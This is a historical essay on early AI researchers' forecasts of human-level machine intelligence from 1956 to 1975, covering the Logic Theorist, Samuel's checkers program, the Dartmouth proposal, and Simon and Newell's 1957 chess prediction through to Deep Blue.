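# Early AI pioneers' predictions of human-level machine intelligence, 1956 to 1975

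## The field and its first programs

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that tries to make machines do things that take intelligence when people do them. The field got its name around the time of a summer meeting at Dartmouth College in 1956, and over the next two decades several of its founders publicly predicted when machines would match the human intellect. That goal is now usually called human-level machine intelligence, meaning a machine able to do essentially all the intellectual work a person can. A forecast of when it will arrive, given as one date or as probabilities spread over many dates, is called a timeline. The founders' wording varied a good deal, so readers have to work out what each of them was forecasting.

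Their computers were slow and had little memory by today's standards. One of the first AI programs ran on JOHNNIAC, a machine at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in Santa Monica, California, that carried out about 15,000 operations a second. *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving* (Newell, Shaw and Simon, 1958) gives its fast memory as 4,096 "words" of 40 bits each, with another 9,216 words on magnetic drums. The total is about 65 kilobytes, far less than one photograph takes up on a phone.

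People mostly used computers for arithmetic. Allen Newell, a researcher at RAND, and Cliff Shaw, a programmer there, found another use while working on a study of Air Force crews. They needed simulated radar screens, which no equipment could produce, so they had a calculating machine work out each aircraft's position and print the result as a map. Herbert Simon, who studied organisations at the Carnegie Institute of Technology in Pittsburgh, advised the RAND project. In *Allen Newell*, a memoir of his colleague, Simon (1997) recalls that all three men saw from the maps that a computer could arrange symbols standing for aeroplanes as well as add numbers.

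That idea grew into symbolic AI, the dominant approach from 1956 to 1975, in which programs manipulate explicit symbols by rules people have written. A symbol can stand for anything, such as a chess piece, a sentence or a step in a plan. No programming language of the time suited the work. Newell, Shaw and Simon had to write their own, and they gave up the version Newell liked best because it would not fit into 4,000 words of memory (Laird and Rosenbloom, *In Pursuit of Mind*, 1992).

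Early AI researchers' ambitions far exceeded what their machines could do. In *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, their 1975 Turing Award lecture, Newell and Simon defined general intelligence as having the same scope as human intelligence. In any real situation, the system's behaviour would suit its ends and adapt to its surroundings, within some limits of speed and complexity. The daily work they described was more modest: a researcher picked one task that seemed to require intelligence, wrote a program for it, and observed how the program did. Researchers started with puzzles and games because these were easy and well structured.

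### Heuristic search

Most of the early programs worked by search. They generated possible steps towards a goal and tested whether any chain of steps reached it. If every position offers *B* choices and the solution lies *D* steps away, there are *B* to the power *D* paths to examine, so ten choices at each of six steps make a million paths. Researchers call this growth the combinatorial explosion. Heuristic search uses rules of thumb, or heuristics, to skip unpromising steps. This can enormously reduce the number of paths to examine, but a heuristic may skip the step that would have worked, so the method is not guaranteed to find a solution.

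Newell and colleagues give a small example from logic, in which the program has to prove "p implies p", where p stands for any sentence ("if it is raining, it is raining"). The program has in memory an axiom, "(p or p) implies p", and a theorem it has already proved, "p implies (p or p)", along with some others. It works backwards from the expression it has to prove and tries its methods in a fixed order.

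1. Substitution. Is there a stored theorem of similar shape that would turn into "p implies p" if one swapped some of its letters? The program finds none.
2. Detachment. If memory holds a theorem of the form "A implies B", and B is the thing wanted, then it is enough to prove A. The program finds that it can rewrite one of its theorems as "p implies (p implies p)". Now A is simply "p". But "p" on its own is not always true, so nobody can prove it, and this path is a dead end.
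3. Chaining. To get from a to c, it is enough to know "a implies b" and then prove "b implies c". Memory holds "p implies (p or p)", so what remains is "(p or p) implies p". That is the axiom, and the proof is complete.

The program's heuristics are simple. It works backward from the goal instead of deriving everything it can from the axioms until the goal appears. It also compares the shapes of the theorems in memory with that of the target and attempts a substitution only in those that are similar, about one in ten. Newell and colleagues estimated that the only complete alternative they had devised, going through all the possibilities in order, would take hundreds or even thousands of years on theorems that the heuristic program proved in minutes.

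### Three early programs

The program in that example is the Logic Theorist. Simon worked through it by hand in December 1955, and Laird and Rosenbloom date its first proof by machine to 9 August 1956. It worked on theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell had tried to put mathematics on a foundation of logic. Its best-known result is that it proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in Chapter 2, or 73%. Newell and colleagues report that about half of the proofs took less than a minute each and most of the others took one to five minutes, while a few took 15 to 45 minutes. The time rose sharply with each extra step in a proof, "perhaps exponentially" in their words.

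These were real proofs, and nobody had told the program how any of them went. The theorems belonged to the simplest part of logic, though, which Newell and colleagues themselves put at about the difficulty of high-school geometry. The program also depended heavily on the order in which it met them. It kept each theorem it proved and could use it for the next, and with all the earlier theorems in memory it proved Theorem 2.12 in about ten seconds, in a single step. With only the axioms in memory it failed on the same theorem. When the experimenters put back one helpful result, Theorem 2.03, it succeeded after fifteen minutes, in three steps. So a good part of the difficulty had gone before the program started, because Whitehead and Russell had laid out the theorems in a sequence where each one helps with those that follow. (More help was not always better. Theorem 2.48 took 45 minutes with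 every earlier theorem available, and about 15 with only the axioms and one well-chosen theorem, because the program had fewer blind alleys to explore.)

Newell and colleagues argued that people had thought problem solving mysterious because nobody could see how simple processes might add up to it. The Logic Theorist solved problems using only simple processes, which they took to show that "nothing more need be added". They knew the standard objection, that two systems can produce the same result by different means, and replied that a mechanism known to be sufficient is better than rival theories whose sufficiency has never been shown. That is a strong argument for the kind of problem the program solved. But the program could only do this branch of logic, so it could not establish how far the argument applies to other kinds of problem.

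The same three men began the General Problem Solver in 1957 as an attempt to write a program that was not limited to one subject. They asked people to think aloud while working on logic problems, and Simon and Newell extracted a method they called means-ends analysis from the record of a single person. The program compares the present situation with the goal, finds the most important difference, and picks an action that tends to reduce differences of that sort. If something blocks the action, the program treats removing the obstacle as a new problem and applies the same method to it. Laird and Rosenbloom illustrate this with a journey from Pittsburgh to an office in Menlo Park, California. The office is more than 2,000 miles away, so the action is to take a plane. But the traveller is not at the airport and has no ticket, so the next two problems are getting to the airport and buying a ticket.

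The General Problem Solver was called "general" because its designers had separated the part that solves problems from the description of a particular task, so the same solving routine could work on several tasks. Newell later called it the first program "to have pretensions to generality", which seems about right. It did solve a variety of problems, but for each new kind a person first had to supply the possible situations, the available actions, and which actions reduced which differences. Simon adds that the research found ways for the program to build some of its own actions and to learn which ones mattered. In the travel example, a programmer has already decided that location, tickets and money matter and that the colour of the traveller's coat does not. Laird and Rosenbloom regard that choice as a key insight in solving any problem, and the General Problem Solver never addressed it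 directly.

Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, wrote a checkers (draughts) program that fell slightly outside symbolic AI because it improved with experience. Like other game programs, it looked some moves ahead and scored each resulting board, assuming that the opponent would always choose the reply that was worst for the program. The score was a weighted sum, *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … , in which each *x* measured a feature of the board, such as how many squares a player's pieces could move to, and each *w* set how much that feature counted. Samuel supplied the features, and the program adjusted the weights as it played. A separate procedure stored positions the program had met so that it did not have to analyse them again.

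Samuel (1959), in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, reported that a computer could learn in 8 or 10 hours of playing time to play better than the person who had written its program. The result is striking, but it compares the program with only one player, whom Samuel (1967), in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, described as "not a very good checker player". In 1967 the program still could not beat the best players, and Samuel had made no progress on the defect he listed first, that it had no effective way of coming up with new features for itself. It could evaluate a board using only the features a person had told it to measure.

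The public heard a more impressive account of Samuel's checkers program. In 1962 it won a game against Robert Nealey, whom IBM billed as a former Connecticut champion and one of the country's foremost players. Jonathan Schaeffer, a computer scientist who later built a much stronger checkers program, analyzed the game in a book that the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* quotes at length. Schaeffer found that Nealey did not win the Connecticut title until 1966 and that he lost the game through an elementary blunder in a drawn position. The program then blundered as well, but Nealey missed the chance to draw. In a rematch by post, Nealey won one game and drew five. Samuel records that the program lost four games by mail to the world champion, Walter Hellman, in 1965 and drew one hurried game against him across the board. Schaeffer reports that it lost all eight of its games against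 Hellman and his challenger in 1966. The two accounts are not entirely consistent, but neither includes a win for the program in these games.

### Forecasts, plans, conjectures and hopes

The founders made at least four kinds of statements about the future of machines, which fail in different ways, but people who write about the period tend to quote them all as predictions.

The British mathematician Alan Turing set the precedent for dated forecasts in 1950. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) summarises his estimate as a 30% pass rate by the year 2000 on the Turing test, in which a questioner tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation alone. The 30% is how often the machine would fool the questioner, not how sure Turing was that a machine would reach that rate.

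A research plan describes what someone intends to try, and it can fail without anyone having been wrong about the future. In 1955, for example, Newell wrote that he aimed to program a computer of the day to learn to play good chess. A conjecture that something is possible in principle has no date. Newell and Simon held in a lecture that any symbol-manipulating machine of sufficient size could, with the right organisation, show general intelligence. Twenty or fifty years without such a machine would not refute that, though they might make it less attractive. A hope expresses only what somebody would like. In the same lecture, Newell and Simon drily mention the recurring hope that a computer fast enough to play good chess by brute force will turn up.

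Armstrong and colleagues instead count every falsifiable statement about future AI as a prediction, and sort predictions into timelines and outcomes, scenarios, plans, and general claims about the field or its obstacles. Their definition excludes bare hopes, which rule nothing out. For vague statements, they advise looking for the most reasonable falsifiable version, without making a claim one dislikes more extreme or a claim one favours more modest. This advice is useful for reading the founders, who could put a plan, a conjecture and a date into one paragraph.

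For each case, then, we need to establish what the machine was supposed to achieve, by when, and how confident the person claimed to be. "Beating a person at checkers" could mean beating Samuel, Nealey or Hellman, which are very different achievements. If the deadline is a span of years, we need to know when the person first made the prediction, and not only when it was printed. Few people attach a probability to their predictions, so the evidence of confidence is often the choice between "will" and "may", or a qualification a few lines further on that later quotations leave out. In his chess paper, for example, Newell thought his design was not far from a good one, but he also wrote that its mechanisms were so complicated that "it is impossible to predict whether they will work".

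## The Dartmouth proposal and the summer of 1956

Artificial intelligence got its name from a grant application, dated 31 August 1955, that asked the Rockefeller Foundation to fund a summer of work. The applicants were John McCarthy, a young mathematician at Dartmouth College; Marvin Minsky, a junior fellow at Harvard; Nathaniel Rochester, who had helped design IBM's 701 computer; and Claude Shannon of Bell Telephone Laboratories, the founder of information theory. Armstrong and colleagues include the application among five of the most famous AI predictions and call it "wildly inaccurate".

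McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955), in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, asked for a two-month study by ten people. They would try to get machines to use language, form abstract concepts, solve problems that only people could solve at the time, and improve themselves. They forecast that "a significant advance" could be made in "one or more of these problems" if a carefully selected group worked on them together for a summer. They did not predict that any machine would be using language by September, let alone doing all the intellectual work a person can.

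In the same paragraph, the four made a much bolder claim, that people could in principle describe every feature of intelligence "so precisely" that a machine could simulate it. They called this a conjecture and proposed to work from it. The claim had no date attached, so one unsuccessful summer could not refute it.

### The seven topics

The joint part of the application is mostly a list of seven topics with a few sentences on each. It often states that little work had been done.

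1. Automatic computers. If a machine can do a job, someone can program a computer to simulate that machine. The hard part is writing the program.
2. Language. Much of human thought may consist of manipulating words by rules, so that to form a generalisation is to admit a new word along with rules for the sentences that contain it. Nobody had yet formulated this idea precisely or worked out examples.
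3. Neuron nets. How might one arrange a set of simulated nerve cells so that they form concepts? Several groups had partial results, and the authors wanted more theory.
4. The size of a calculation. If a machine can check whether an answer is right, it can in principle solve the problem by trying every possible answer in order. The authors dismissed this as inefficient and wanted a theory of how complex a calculation is.
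5. Self-improvement. A truly intelligent machine would probably improve itself, and some existing schemes for this deserved further study.
6. Abstractions. The authors thought it worthwhile to classify the kinds of abstraction and to describe how a machine could form them from sensory data.
7. Randomness and creativity. Creative thinking might differ from competent, unimaginative thinking by some randomness, guided by intuition. They called this conjecture "fairly attractive and yet clearly incomplete".

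The Dartmouth proposal's most relevant remark on timing comes under its first topic. The proposal acknowledged that the computers of the day might be too slow and too small to simulate many of the brain's higher functions, but it identified the major obstacle as "our inability to write programs taking full advantage of what we have". If that was right, researchers didn't have to wait for better hardware, and ten clever people working for a summer could provide what the field lacked. This made the project attractive, but it gave no indication of how long the work would take. Engineers can plot how computer speed increases from year to year, but nobody in 1955 had a way to measure how far off an unwritten program was.

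Each of the four also described what he would work on, and in his description Rochester made the application's only comment on how long a full solution might take. He had been working on and off for about five years on how a machine could show originality. He thought one could either find out how the brain does it and copy that, or pick a class of problems that require originality and try to write a program to solve them. Either approach "would probably eventually succeed", he thought, but he could not say which would be quicker or "how many years or generations it would take". Rochester was writing only about originality, but a machine able to do all of a person's intellectual work would also have to be original, so human-level machine intelligence could hardly come sooner.

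The personal statements also contain some short-range forecasts, which are easier to check. Rochester expected to finish a set of experiments on how the brain forms concepts, and a final report, by the following summer. A paper by him and others on simulating the psychologist Donald Hebb's theory of the brain did appear in the proceedings of a September 1956 symposium. Minsky hoped that by the summer he would have a design, nearly ready for programming, for a machine that built a model of its surroundings and tried out actions in the model first. After the summer he moved away from modelling the brain altogether. McCarthy hoped to devise an artificial language in which a computer could make conjectures and refer to its own progress. By his later account, his ideas about putting common-sense knowledge into logic were still too poorly formed to present that summer, and he took two more years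 to produce a paper. So these people did not forecast their own work especially well, even a year ahead.

Shannon was the most cautious about method. He observed that people who discussed mechanised intelligence often thought of the most advanced human activities, such as proving theorems, writing music or playing chess. He proposed to start with very simple environments and work up from there.

### How a modest forecast became a promise

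Retellings tend to lose the distinction between the conjecture and the forecast. According to the Computer History Museum's *The 1956 Dartmouth Workshop and its Immediate Consequences*, the four "hoped to prove" that a machine could simulate every feature of intelligence, but they had proposed to assume this. The small change turns the workshop's starting assumption into its intended result.

The most detailed history of the event, Grace Solomonoff's *Ray Solomonoff and the Dartmouth Summer Research Project in Artificial Intelligence, 1956*, also contains a slip. She worked from the Foundation's file and the notes of her late husband Ray, who attended. When she quotes the forecast, she replaces "in one or more of these problems" with a bracketed phrase about components of intelligence, which removes the authors' most important qualification. She also writes that the workshop "never achieved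 its vision of a thinking machine", and Judith Hertog writes in Dartmouth's alumni magazine that the conference "didn't come close to building the thinking machine McCarthy had envisioned". McCarthy did have such a machine in mind, and the workshop did not build it, but the authors never told the Foundation that they would build one in 1956.

Some confusion also comes from surviving copies of the proposal, which often end with a list of people interested in "the artificial intelligence problem", defined there as making a machine behave in ways we would call intelligent in a human. The list includes people who "participated in or visited" the project, so it must date from after the summer, and Grace Solomonoff notes that the definition was missing from her husband's copy. Even this definition sets a lower target than it seems to, since a machine that played good checkers would arguably meet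 it.

### What the Foundation doubted

McCarthy first approached the Rockefeller Foundation in February 1955. In June he and Shannon met Robert Morison, its director of biological and medical research, who was very unsure that money would be available for something so visionary. The application asked for $13,500, most of it for salaries: $1,200 for each participant of faculty rank whose employer was not paying, and $700 each for two graduate students. (In the version that circulates online, the items add up to only $13,000.)

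According to the Rockefeller Archive Center, Morison offered $7,500 for five weeks, about 56% of the sum requested. Warren Weaver, who directed the Foundation's natural sciences work and had written a book with Shannon, gave the idea only limited support and left the decision to Morison. Morison explained the decision to McCarthy in a letter dated 30 November 1955. He wrote that people at the Foundation found mathematical models of thought "very challenging for the long run" but still hard to grasp clearly. They thought this justified "a modest gamble" but were very hesitant to risk any substantial amount.

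Morison was not an expert and did not claim to be one, but his view that the subject had a long-term future, though much about it was unclear at the time, has held up better than the hopes of most people who knew more about it.

### Who came, and for how long

By May 1956 McCarthy was planning for eleven people to attend. Six would stay for the full period, three for four weeks, and Allen Newell and Herbert Simon for the first two weeks. He told Morison that the group would concentrate on programming a computer to form concepts and generalisations, though this might change once everybody met.

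Two of the six people expected at Dartmouth for the whole summer, the British physicist Donald MacKay and John Holland of the University of Michigan, did not come. Only McCarthy, Minsky and Ray Solomonoff, who worked on prediction and probability, stayed for the whole summer. Rochester was busy with a new IBM computer and sent a student, Trenchard More, in his place for three weeks. Newell and Simon came for a few days, and many others stayed for a day or less.

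People have given the workshop's length as five or six weeks. The Archive Center's "five-week gathering" matches the period the Foundation paid for, but according to notes Ray Solomonoff made at the time, the workshop lasted roughly eight weeks, from about 18 June to 17 August. More's and Minsky's notes match his. Solomonoff's list of attendees has twenty entries, one of them identified only as a friend of another visitor. Larger counts come from lists that include people who were only invited or interested, such as the list of 47 names McCarthy sent round afterwards.

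Twenty people attended over the eight weeks, but they were rarely there together. On a typical day, between three and about eight were present. During two of his weeks there, More took attendance. In the first, 16 to 20 July, the whole workshop consisted of McCarthy, More, Solomonoff and a visitor named Tom Etter. They had the top floor of the mathematics department to themselves, and one afternoon they looked up "heuristic" in the dictionary.

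The group never settled on a joint project. On 7 August, with ten days left, McCarthy was still asking the others about working together on chess, and Solomonoff recorded their replies. Minsky was "very much against chess" and wanted to work on geometry. Arthur Samuel thought checkers would work equally well. Rochester preferred problems from a probability textbook but would accept chess if there was nothing better. Julian Bigelow, an engineer, was willing to tolerate chess or any other approach, and was "not so optimistic" about how good thinking machines could be in a few years.

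### What the summer produced

Newell and Simon had the most to show. They presented the Logic Theorist, which they had largely designed before they arrived. *Conjoined Twins*, a column in Communications of the ACM on the history of the field, reports that Newell claimed to have already solved many of the problems others were still considering. Samuel was the only other participant with results from a working program, while McCarthy said that he and Minsky "had theories."

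Several of the summer's ideas led to later work. Minsky suggested a program for proving theorems in plane geometry that would use a diagram and try to prove only what was true in it, which would shorten the search considerably. Rochester took the idea back to IBM, where Herbert Gelernter had built such a program by 1959. McCarthy liked the way Newell and Simon stored information as linked lists but disliked their programming language, and by 1958 he had started on his own, Lisp. Solomonoff wrote 175 pages on how a machine might predict the next symbol in a sequence. This work grew, partly because of a remark by McCarthy, into a mathematical theory of prediction that gives more weight to explanations that can be written as shorter computer programs.

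The participants also recognized some of the obstacles. When the British psychiatrist Ross Ashby described his homeostat, a machine that adjusted its own wiring until it became stable, More noted that the time this took rose exponentially with the number of units. McCarthy argued in the same discussion that the only real problem was speeding up search.

Lisp and Solomonoff's theory both mattered a great deal later, and could be cited as the "significant advance" described in the application. But Lisp came two years afterwards and was a tool for research on the problems, and Solomonoff was pursuing an interest he had before he arrived. In a summary written that August, Solomonoff found the project not very suggestive, and listed among its benefits that he had learned "how poor most thought in this field is". He added that "these guys" might eventually invent a thinking machine just by working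 on more and more interesting special problems, but he gave no date.

The more lasting result was institutional. McCarthy recalled that when he and Minsky proposed an AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1958, they met with enthusiasm "rather than with a blank stare". The Communications of the ACM column describes AI as initially a brand that researchers at a few elite institutions used to link their work to lofty goals and win support.

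### Was it the best estimate available?

Armstrong and colleagues judge that the proposal, though inaccurate, would have seemed the most reliable estimate given what a fair-minded reader could have known in 1955. They explain why in *AI prediction case study 1*, a version of their Dartmouth chapter that they posted online.

Armstrong and colleagues begin with the organisers' expertise. Because some of the four had built computers or programming tools, they expect all of them to have had direct feedback about what computers could and could not do. This is true of Rochester, but McCarthy's recollections weaken the case for himself and Minsky. In *The Dartmouth Conference* (1987), written from memory, McCarthy says that he did not think much about using computers until 1955, and that Minsky's 1954 thesis was not about using them either. So half of the organisers had little experience of getting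 computers to do anything like what they were proposing.

They also see in the proposal an implicit appeal to the organisers' record. The organisers were used to building a simple model of a hard problem and then improving it, and the problems of intelligence looked similar to those they had already worked on. That is a reasonable way to forecast if the new problems do resemble the old ones, but nobody had shown that they did. A reader who commented on the post suggested a different reference class (the set of past cases used to estimate the chances of a new one). Because the application had a scope, a staff and a schedule, the reader would compare it with ambitious scientific and industrial projects, whose planners often fit their estimates to the deadline and the budget. I see no problem with this comparison for the summer project, but it is little help in judging the undated conjecture.

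The best argument from Armstrong and colleagues is that there was no reason to suspect that parsing English would be much harder than what computers already did. By 1955 computers could do mathematics that only skilled people had managed before. Nobody had yet noticed what researchers now call Moravec's paradox, that high-level reasoning takes little computation while seeing and moving take an enormous amount. The argument is mostly fair, although the application itself gave some reason for suspicion. In it, McCarthy listed several properties of English that every formal language so far had lacked. One was that English speakers can use the language to discuss their own progress on a problem.

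Armstrong and colleagues list the objections that were available at the time. Philosophers had long pointed out how subtle the mind is, and the early successes of formal models might have been the easy ones. The IBM 701 had only 73,728 bits of memory, about nine kilobytes, so anyone who expected intelligence from such a machine had to assume most of the brain's processing was wasted. Armstrong and colleagues would have liked more humility in the proposal about which parts might turn out to be hard. But it already shows a fair amount in the remarks about incomplete conjectures and unformulated ideas, and above all in Rochester's "years or generations".

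"Wildly inaccurate" is also too strong for what the four wrote. *AI prediction case study 1* classes the application as a plan, which it defines as a conditional prediction that if someone carries out the plan, it will succeed. The group never worked together for a summer as planned, so the plan was not carried out and the forecast was not properly tested. This only partly excuses the organisers, who had also assumed that ten researchers would put their own projects aside. The four did not claim that the tasks would be easy, although the case study implies that they did, and Rochester called his "such a hard problem".

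The case study adds that nobody had completed any of the tasks "even today", but it predates the recent progress in machine translation and text generation, which the Communications of the ACM column describes as working with "startling accuracy". These systems are neural networks, which are distantly related to the third topic on the list.

The conjecture was reasonable in 1955, and Armstrong and colleagues are right to defend it against hindsight. But the application contains almost nothing that can be assessed as an estimate of when human-level machine intelligence would arrive, and its best statement about timing is Rochester's admission that he did not know.

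### What McCarthy expected

McCarthy seems to have hoped for more than he put in the application, and he may have continued to do so for some years. Hans Moravec, a roboticist who was a student at Stanford in the 1970s, reported in his book *Mind Children* (1988) that McCarthy founded the university's AI project in 1963 with the goal of building a fully intelligent machine in a decade. If so, the target date was 1973, and the project missed it. But this is a second-hand report, published 25 years later by someone who was not there at the start. A goal is also weaker evidence of what McCarthy expected than a forecast would be, since a laboratory director can aim for ten years while expecting the work to take much longer.

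McCarthy is also credited with saying that human-level AI would take "five to 500 years". The earliest known version of the remark dates from 1977. Counted from then, the range runs from 1982 to 2477, which is so wide that the prediction could almost not be wrong. The range suggests he thought human-level AI required a new idea, and that nobody could predict when it would come.

In 2006, at the workshop's fiftieth anniversary, McCarthy wrote in *The Dartmouth Workshop* that his "hope for a breakthrough towards human-level AI" had not come true that summer. He said there were three reasons the workshop had not gone as planned, but gave only two. The Foundation had given half the money requested, and, as the main reason, the participants had their own research agendas and "weren't much deflected from them". The complaint about money is doubtful, because in 1987 he had written that he did not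 believe they had spent all of the $7,500. He wrote then that the problem was that the money arrived in December, when most people had already made their summer plans.

Separate agendas explain why there was so little joint work, but not why the breakthrough failed to come in the following fifty years, when many more people worked on the problem with far more money and far better machines. McCarthy said human-level AI still required new ideas, and in 2006 he could see no well-accepted, plausible plan for reaching it.

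## Simon and Newell's four ten-year predictions of 1957

The Dartmouth application had set a timetable only for one summer's work. Herbert Simon went much further on 14 November 1957, in an address at the banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. His listeners applied mathematics to practical decisions, such as what a factory should make and in what order, so they knew computers mainly as calculating machines. The society's journal printed the address early in 1958 as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958), which describes the content as joint work that Simon happened to deliver.

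### The argument of the address

In the long extracts reprinted by the blog Conversable Economist, Simon began by dividing problems into two kinds. A problem is well-structured if it can be stated explicitly and in numbers, and a known method can solve it with a feasible amount of computing. All other problems are ill-structured. An executive drafting a sick-leave policy, for instance, "is searching for words, not numbers". Simon told the operations researchers that most executive decisions, including most of the very important ones, were closer to the ill-structured kind. He said operations research had so far done more for the production-scheduling clerk than for the vice-president.

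He argued that heuristic programs would change this because they could find solutions where no systematic method was available, and he listed what such programs could already do. One by Oliver Selfridge and Gerald Dinneen had learned to tell the letter O from the letter A. The Logic Theorist found proofs. A manufacturer had a computer that designed small electric motors from customers' specifications, another computer played "a pretty fair game of checkers", several could play rudimentary chess, and one at the University of Illinois composed music. The list was fair for 1957, but none of these programs did work similar to drafting a sick-leave policy. Simon called his assertions very strong and warned that successful examples were "still very few", but people who quote the predictions tend to leave out this warning.

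Given these programs and the pace of the research, Simon said he was willing to make four predictions for the next ten years. He gave no probabilities and worded each prediction with "will". He then made the much broader claim that there were "now in the world machines that think, that learn, and that create", and that "in a visible future" the range of problems they could handle would be "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied".

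The broad claim comes close to a forecast of human-level machine intelligence, but it has no date. It also concerns only the range of problems machines would handle, not how well they would handle them. Muehlhauser (2016), who reviewed old AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, finds Simon's meaning unclear, though next to the ten-year predictions the claim sounds to him like a matter of the next few decades. That reading is probably right, since in 1960 Simon forecast that machines would be capable of any human work within twenty years. Still, nobody can judge the 1957 claim wrong as of 1967, and people who give it a ten-year deadline have conflated it with the ten-year predictions.

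Richard Bellman, a mathematician at RAND, objected almost at once. In *Letter to the Editor—On "Heuristic Problem Solving," by Simon and Newell* (1958), he offers a mock rule for making predictions, the Principle of Optimism: "Never make negative predictions." In *Letter to the Editor—Reply* (1958), Simon and Newell say he accused them of being incorrect, irresponsible and sensationalist. According to Gigerenzer and Goldstein in *Herbert Simon on mind as computer*, Bellman thought it irresponsible to describe machines as thinking, learning and creating without careful definitions. Simon and Newell replied that they meant by these words exactly what people mean when they apply them to humans. Their address therefore cannot be defended by giving the words a weaker, technical sense.

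People who have scored the four predictions disagree about which came true. In Stewart's interview *Herbert A. Simon* (1994), for the magazine Omni, Simon maintained that all but the chess prediction had come true within the ten years. Acquisition Talk's *General AI and the principle of optimism* (2019) counts only the chess prediction as ever having come true. Much of the disagreement arises because Simon paraphrased the predictions more loosely in 1994 than he had stated them in 1957.

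### A computer as world chess champion

Simon first predicted that a computer would become "the world's chess champion" within the ten years, provided that the rules allowed it to compete. The deadline was November 1967, ten years after the address.

Chess programs at the time were very weak. Hans Berliner, a chess player who later wrote programs, knew of the one by Newell, Shaw and Simon. In a memoir reprinted in the Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon*, he recalled his reaction to the prediction: "I laughed, because I knew too much about chess". (He misremembers the address as taking place in 1956.) He saw nothing in the program resembling master play, and it had never played a tournament game. Simon told Stewart that the program played "not well" and did not dispute that it had lost to a ten-year-old, though he called the child "a pretty bright one".

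Chess programs had made real progress by 1967. Richard Greenblatt's program at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology beat Hubert Dreyfus, the philosopher who had publicised the loss to the child, and Berliner found Greenblatt's work impressive enough that he tried writing his own program. Simon and George Baylor had built MATER, which looked only for forced checkmates. According to Simon, it found most of the famous combinations in chess books without examining more than 100 choices. But MATER handled only one phase of the game, and no program played nearly as well as the world champion.

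After the deadline passed, some experts made the opposite mistake and underestimated chess programs. Around 1973 the chess player David Levy speculated that no program would earn the title of International Master, well below world champion, before the turn of the century. Afflictor's *I Am Absolutely Sure That In Due Course…* reprints his view that an electronic world champion belonged in science fiction. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, McDermott (1997) admits that in 1996 he told his AI students it would be many years before a computer could challenge the best humans.

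In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ to 2½. According to Scientific American, it was the first machine to beat a reigning champion in a six-game match. The win came 39 and a half years after the address, about four times the ten years Simon had predicted.

In *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, a post to a mailing list, Sullivan (1997) accepted Deep Blue as the "world's chess champion" because Kasparov was widely regarded as the best human player, though he noted that no major chess organisation had recognised the match as a title match. Crocker (1997), in *Re: Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, thought a computer would need a few more years to earn the title. He argued that IBM had built Deep Blue specifically to beat Kasparov, and that it would probably not have survived the preliminary rounds of a championship. His objection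 is reasonable, since a champion has to beat many styles of play, but it would move the date by only a few years.

Taken literally, the proviso about the rules means that Simon's prediction could not have been wrong, in 1967 or at any other time, if the championship excluded computers. The sensible reading is that a computer would play well enough to win the title if the organisers let it enter. That prediction was clearly false in 1967 and arguably true in 1997.

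### What chess was supposed to show

In a 1983 book quoted by Muehlhauser, Edward Feigenbaum, a former student of Simon's, and the writer Pamela McCorduck explained why chess mattered to the young researchers of the 1950s and 1960s. These researchers thought that certain great principles lay behind all intelligent behaviour, and that they could isolate those principles in chess as easily as anywhere else and then apply them to other work. Whoever found the essence of great chess, they believed, would have found the core of human intellect. Regan (2017), in *Chess and Informatics*, repeats the nickname "the drosophila of AI" for chess, which he credits to Simon and McCarthy, after the Soviet mathematician Alexander Kronrod. Drosophila is the fruit fly that geneticists use to study heredity in general.

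Chess has exact rules and a clear winner, but too many possible continuations for anyone to examine them all. Simon held that grandmasters seldom consider more than 100 possibilities, so they must have a very good way of choosing which ones to examine. If people used the same method to design products or run companies, a program that had it would be valuable far beyond chess. Newell likewise described his 1955 chess project as a way to learn what kinds of programs could handle "ultracomplicated problems".

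Simon already had some evidence that the plan was harder than it looked. In a January 1956 letter to the Dutch chess psychologist Adriaan de Groot, reproduced in Simon's autobiography, *Models of My Life* (Simon, 1991), he explained why he and Newell had put chess aside for logic. They had found that in chess too much of the processing happened unconsciously, in the eye and the parts of the nervous system closest to it, and that this perceptual side of thought was the hardest to simulate. Less than two years later he predicted a computer chess champion within ten years. He may have expected to solve this problem quickly, as he and Newell had with logic, but he gave no reason in the address to think they would.

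Deep Blue got around the difficulty. *The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue* (Seirawan, Simon and Munakata, 1997) contains two accounts of how it won, one by the grandmaster Yasser Seirawan and the other by Simon and the computer scientist Toshinori Munakata. Seirawan credits "brute calculating ability" and puts its speed at 200 million positions a second. Simon and Munakata's figure works out at about 100 million a second, or 18 billion in the three minutes available for an average move, but they deny that speed explains the improvement over the version Kasparov beat in 1996.

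IBM had doubled the machine's speed between the two matches. But after discarding the lines not worth pursuing, the program still had on average four or five continuations to consider at each turn, so they reason that twice the speed let it look only about half a turn further ahead. Yet Kasparov and the grandmasters who watched saw a qualitative change, especially in how the machine adapted to different kinds of position. They conclude that most of the improvement must have come from added chess knowledge: a large store of openings, better estimates of how good a position is, and an ability to recognise types of position and weigh their features differently. A bishop, for example, may be worth more with one arrangement of pawns than with another.

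I think this explains well why the 1997 machine was better than the 1996 one, but it explains much less well why either machine could compete with Kasparov. Simon and Munakata estimate that a human player almost certainly never examines more than 1,000 branches before a move outside the memorised openings, while Deep Blue examined billions of positions. Knowledge may have decided the match, but it was added to a search that no human player could have carried out. Simon and Munakata concede much of this, writing that IBM did not mean the strategy to imitate a person and that the machine was still far behind people in recognising patterns and using them for intuition and creativity.

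In people, great chess depends on perception, memory and judgement, which they also use for other things. Researchers wrongly inferred that a machine would need the same abilities to play as well. Deep Blue reached the same level through search, which did not make it any better at recognising a face or drafting a policy. Feigenbaum and McCorduck had noticed that even among people, some brilliant chess players are otherwise unexceptional, and some brilliant people play mediocre chess.

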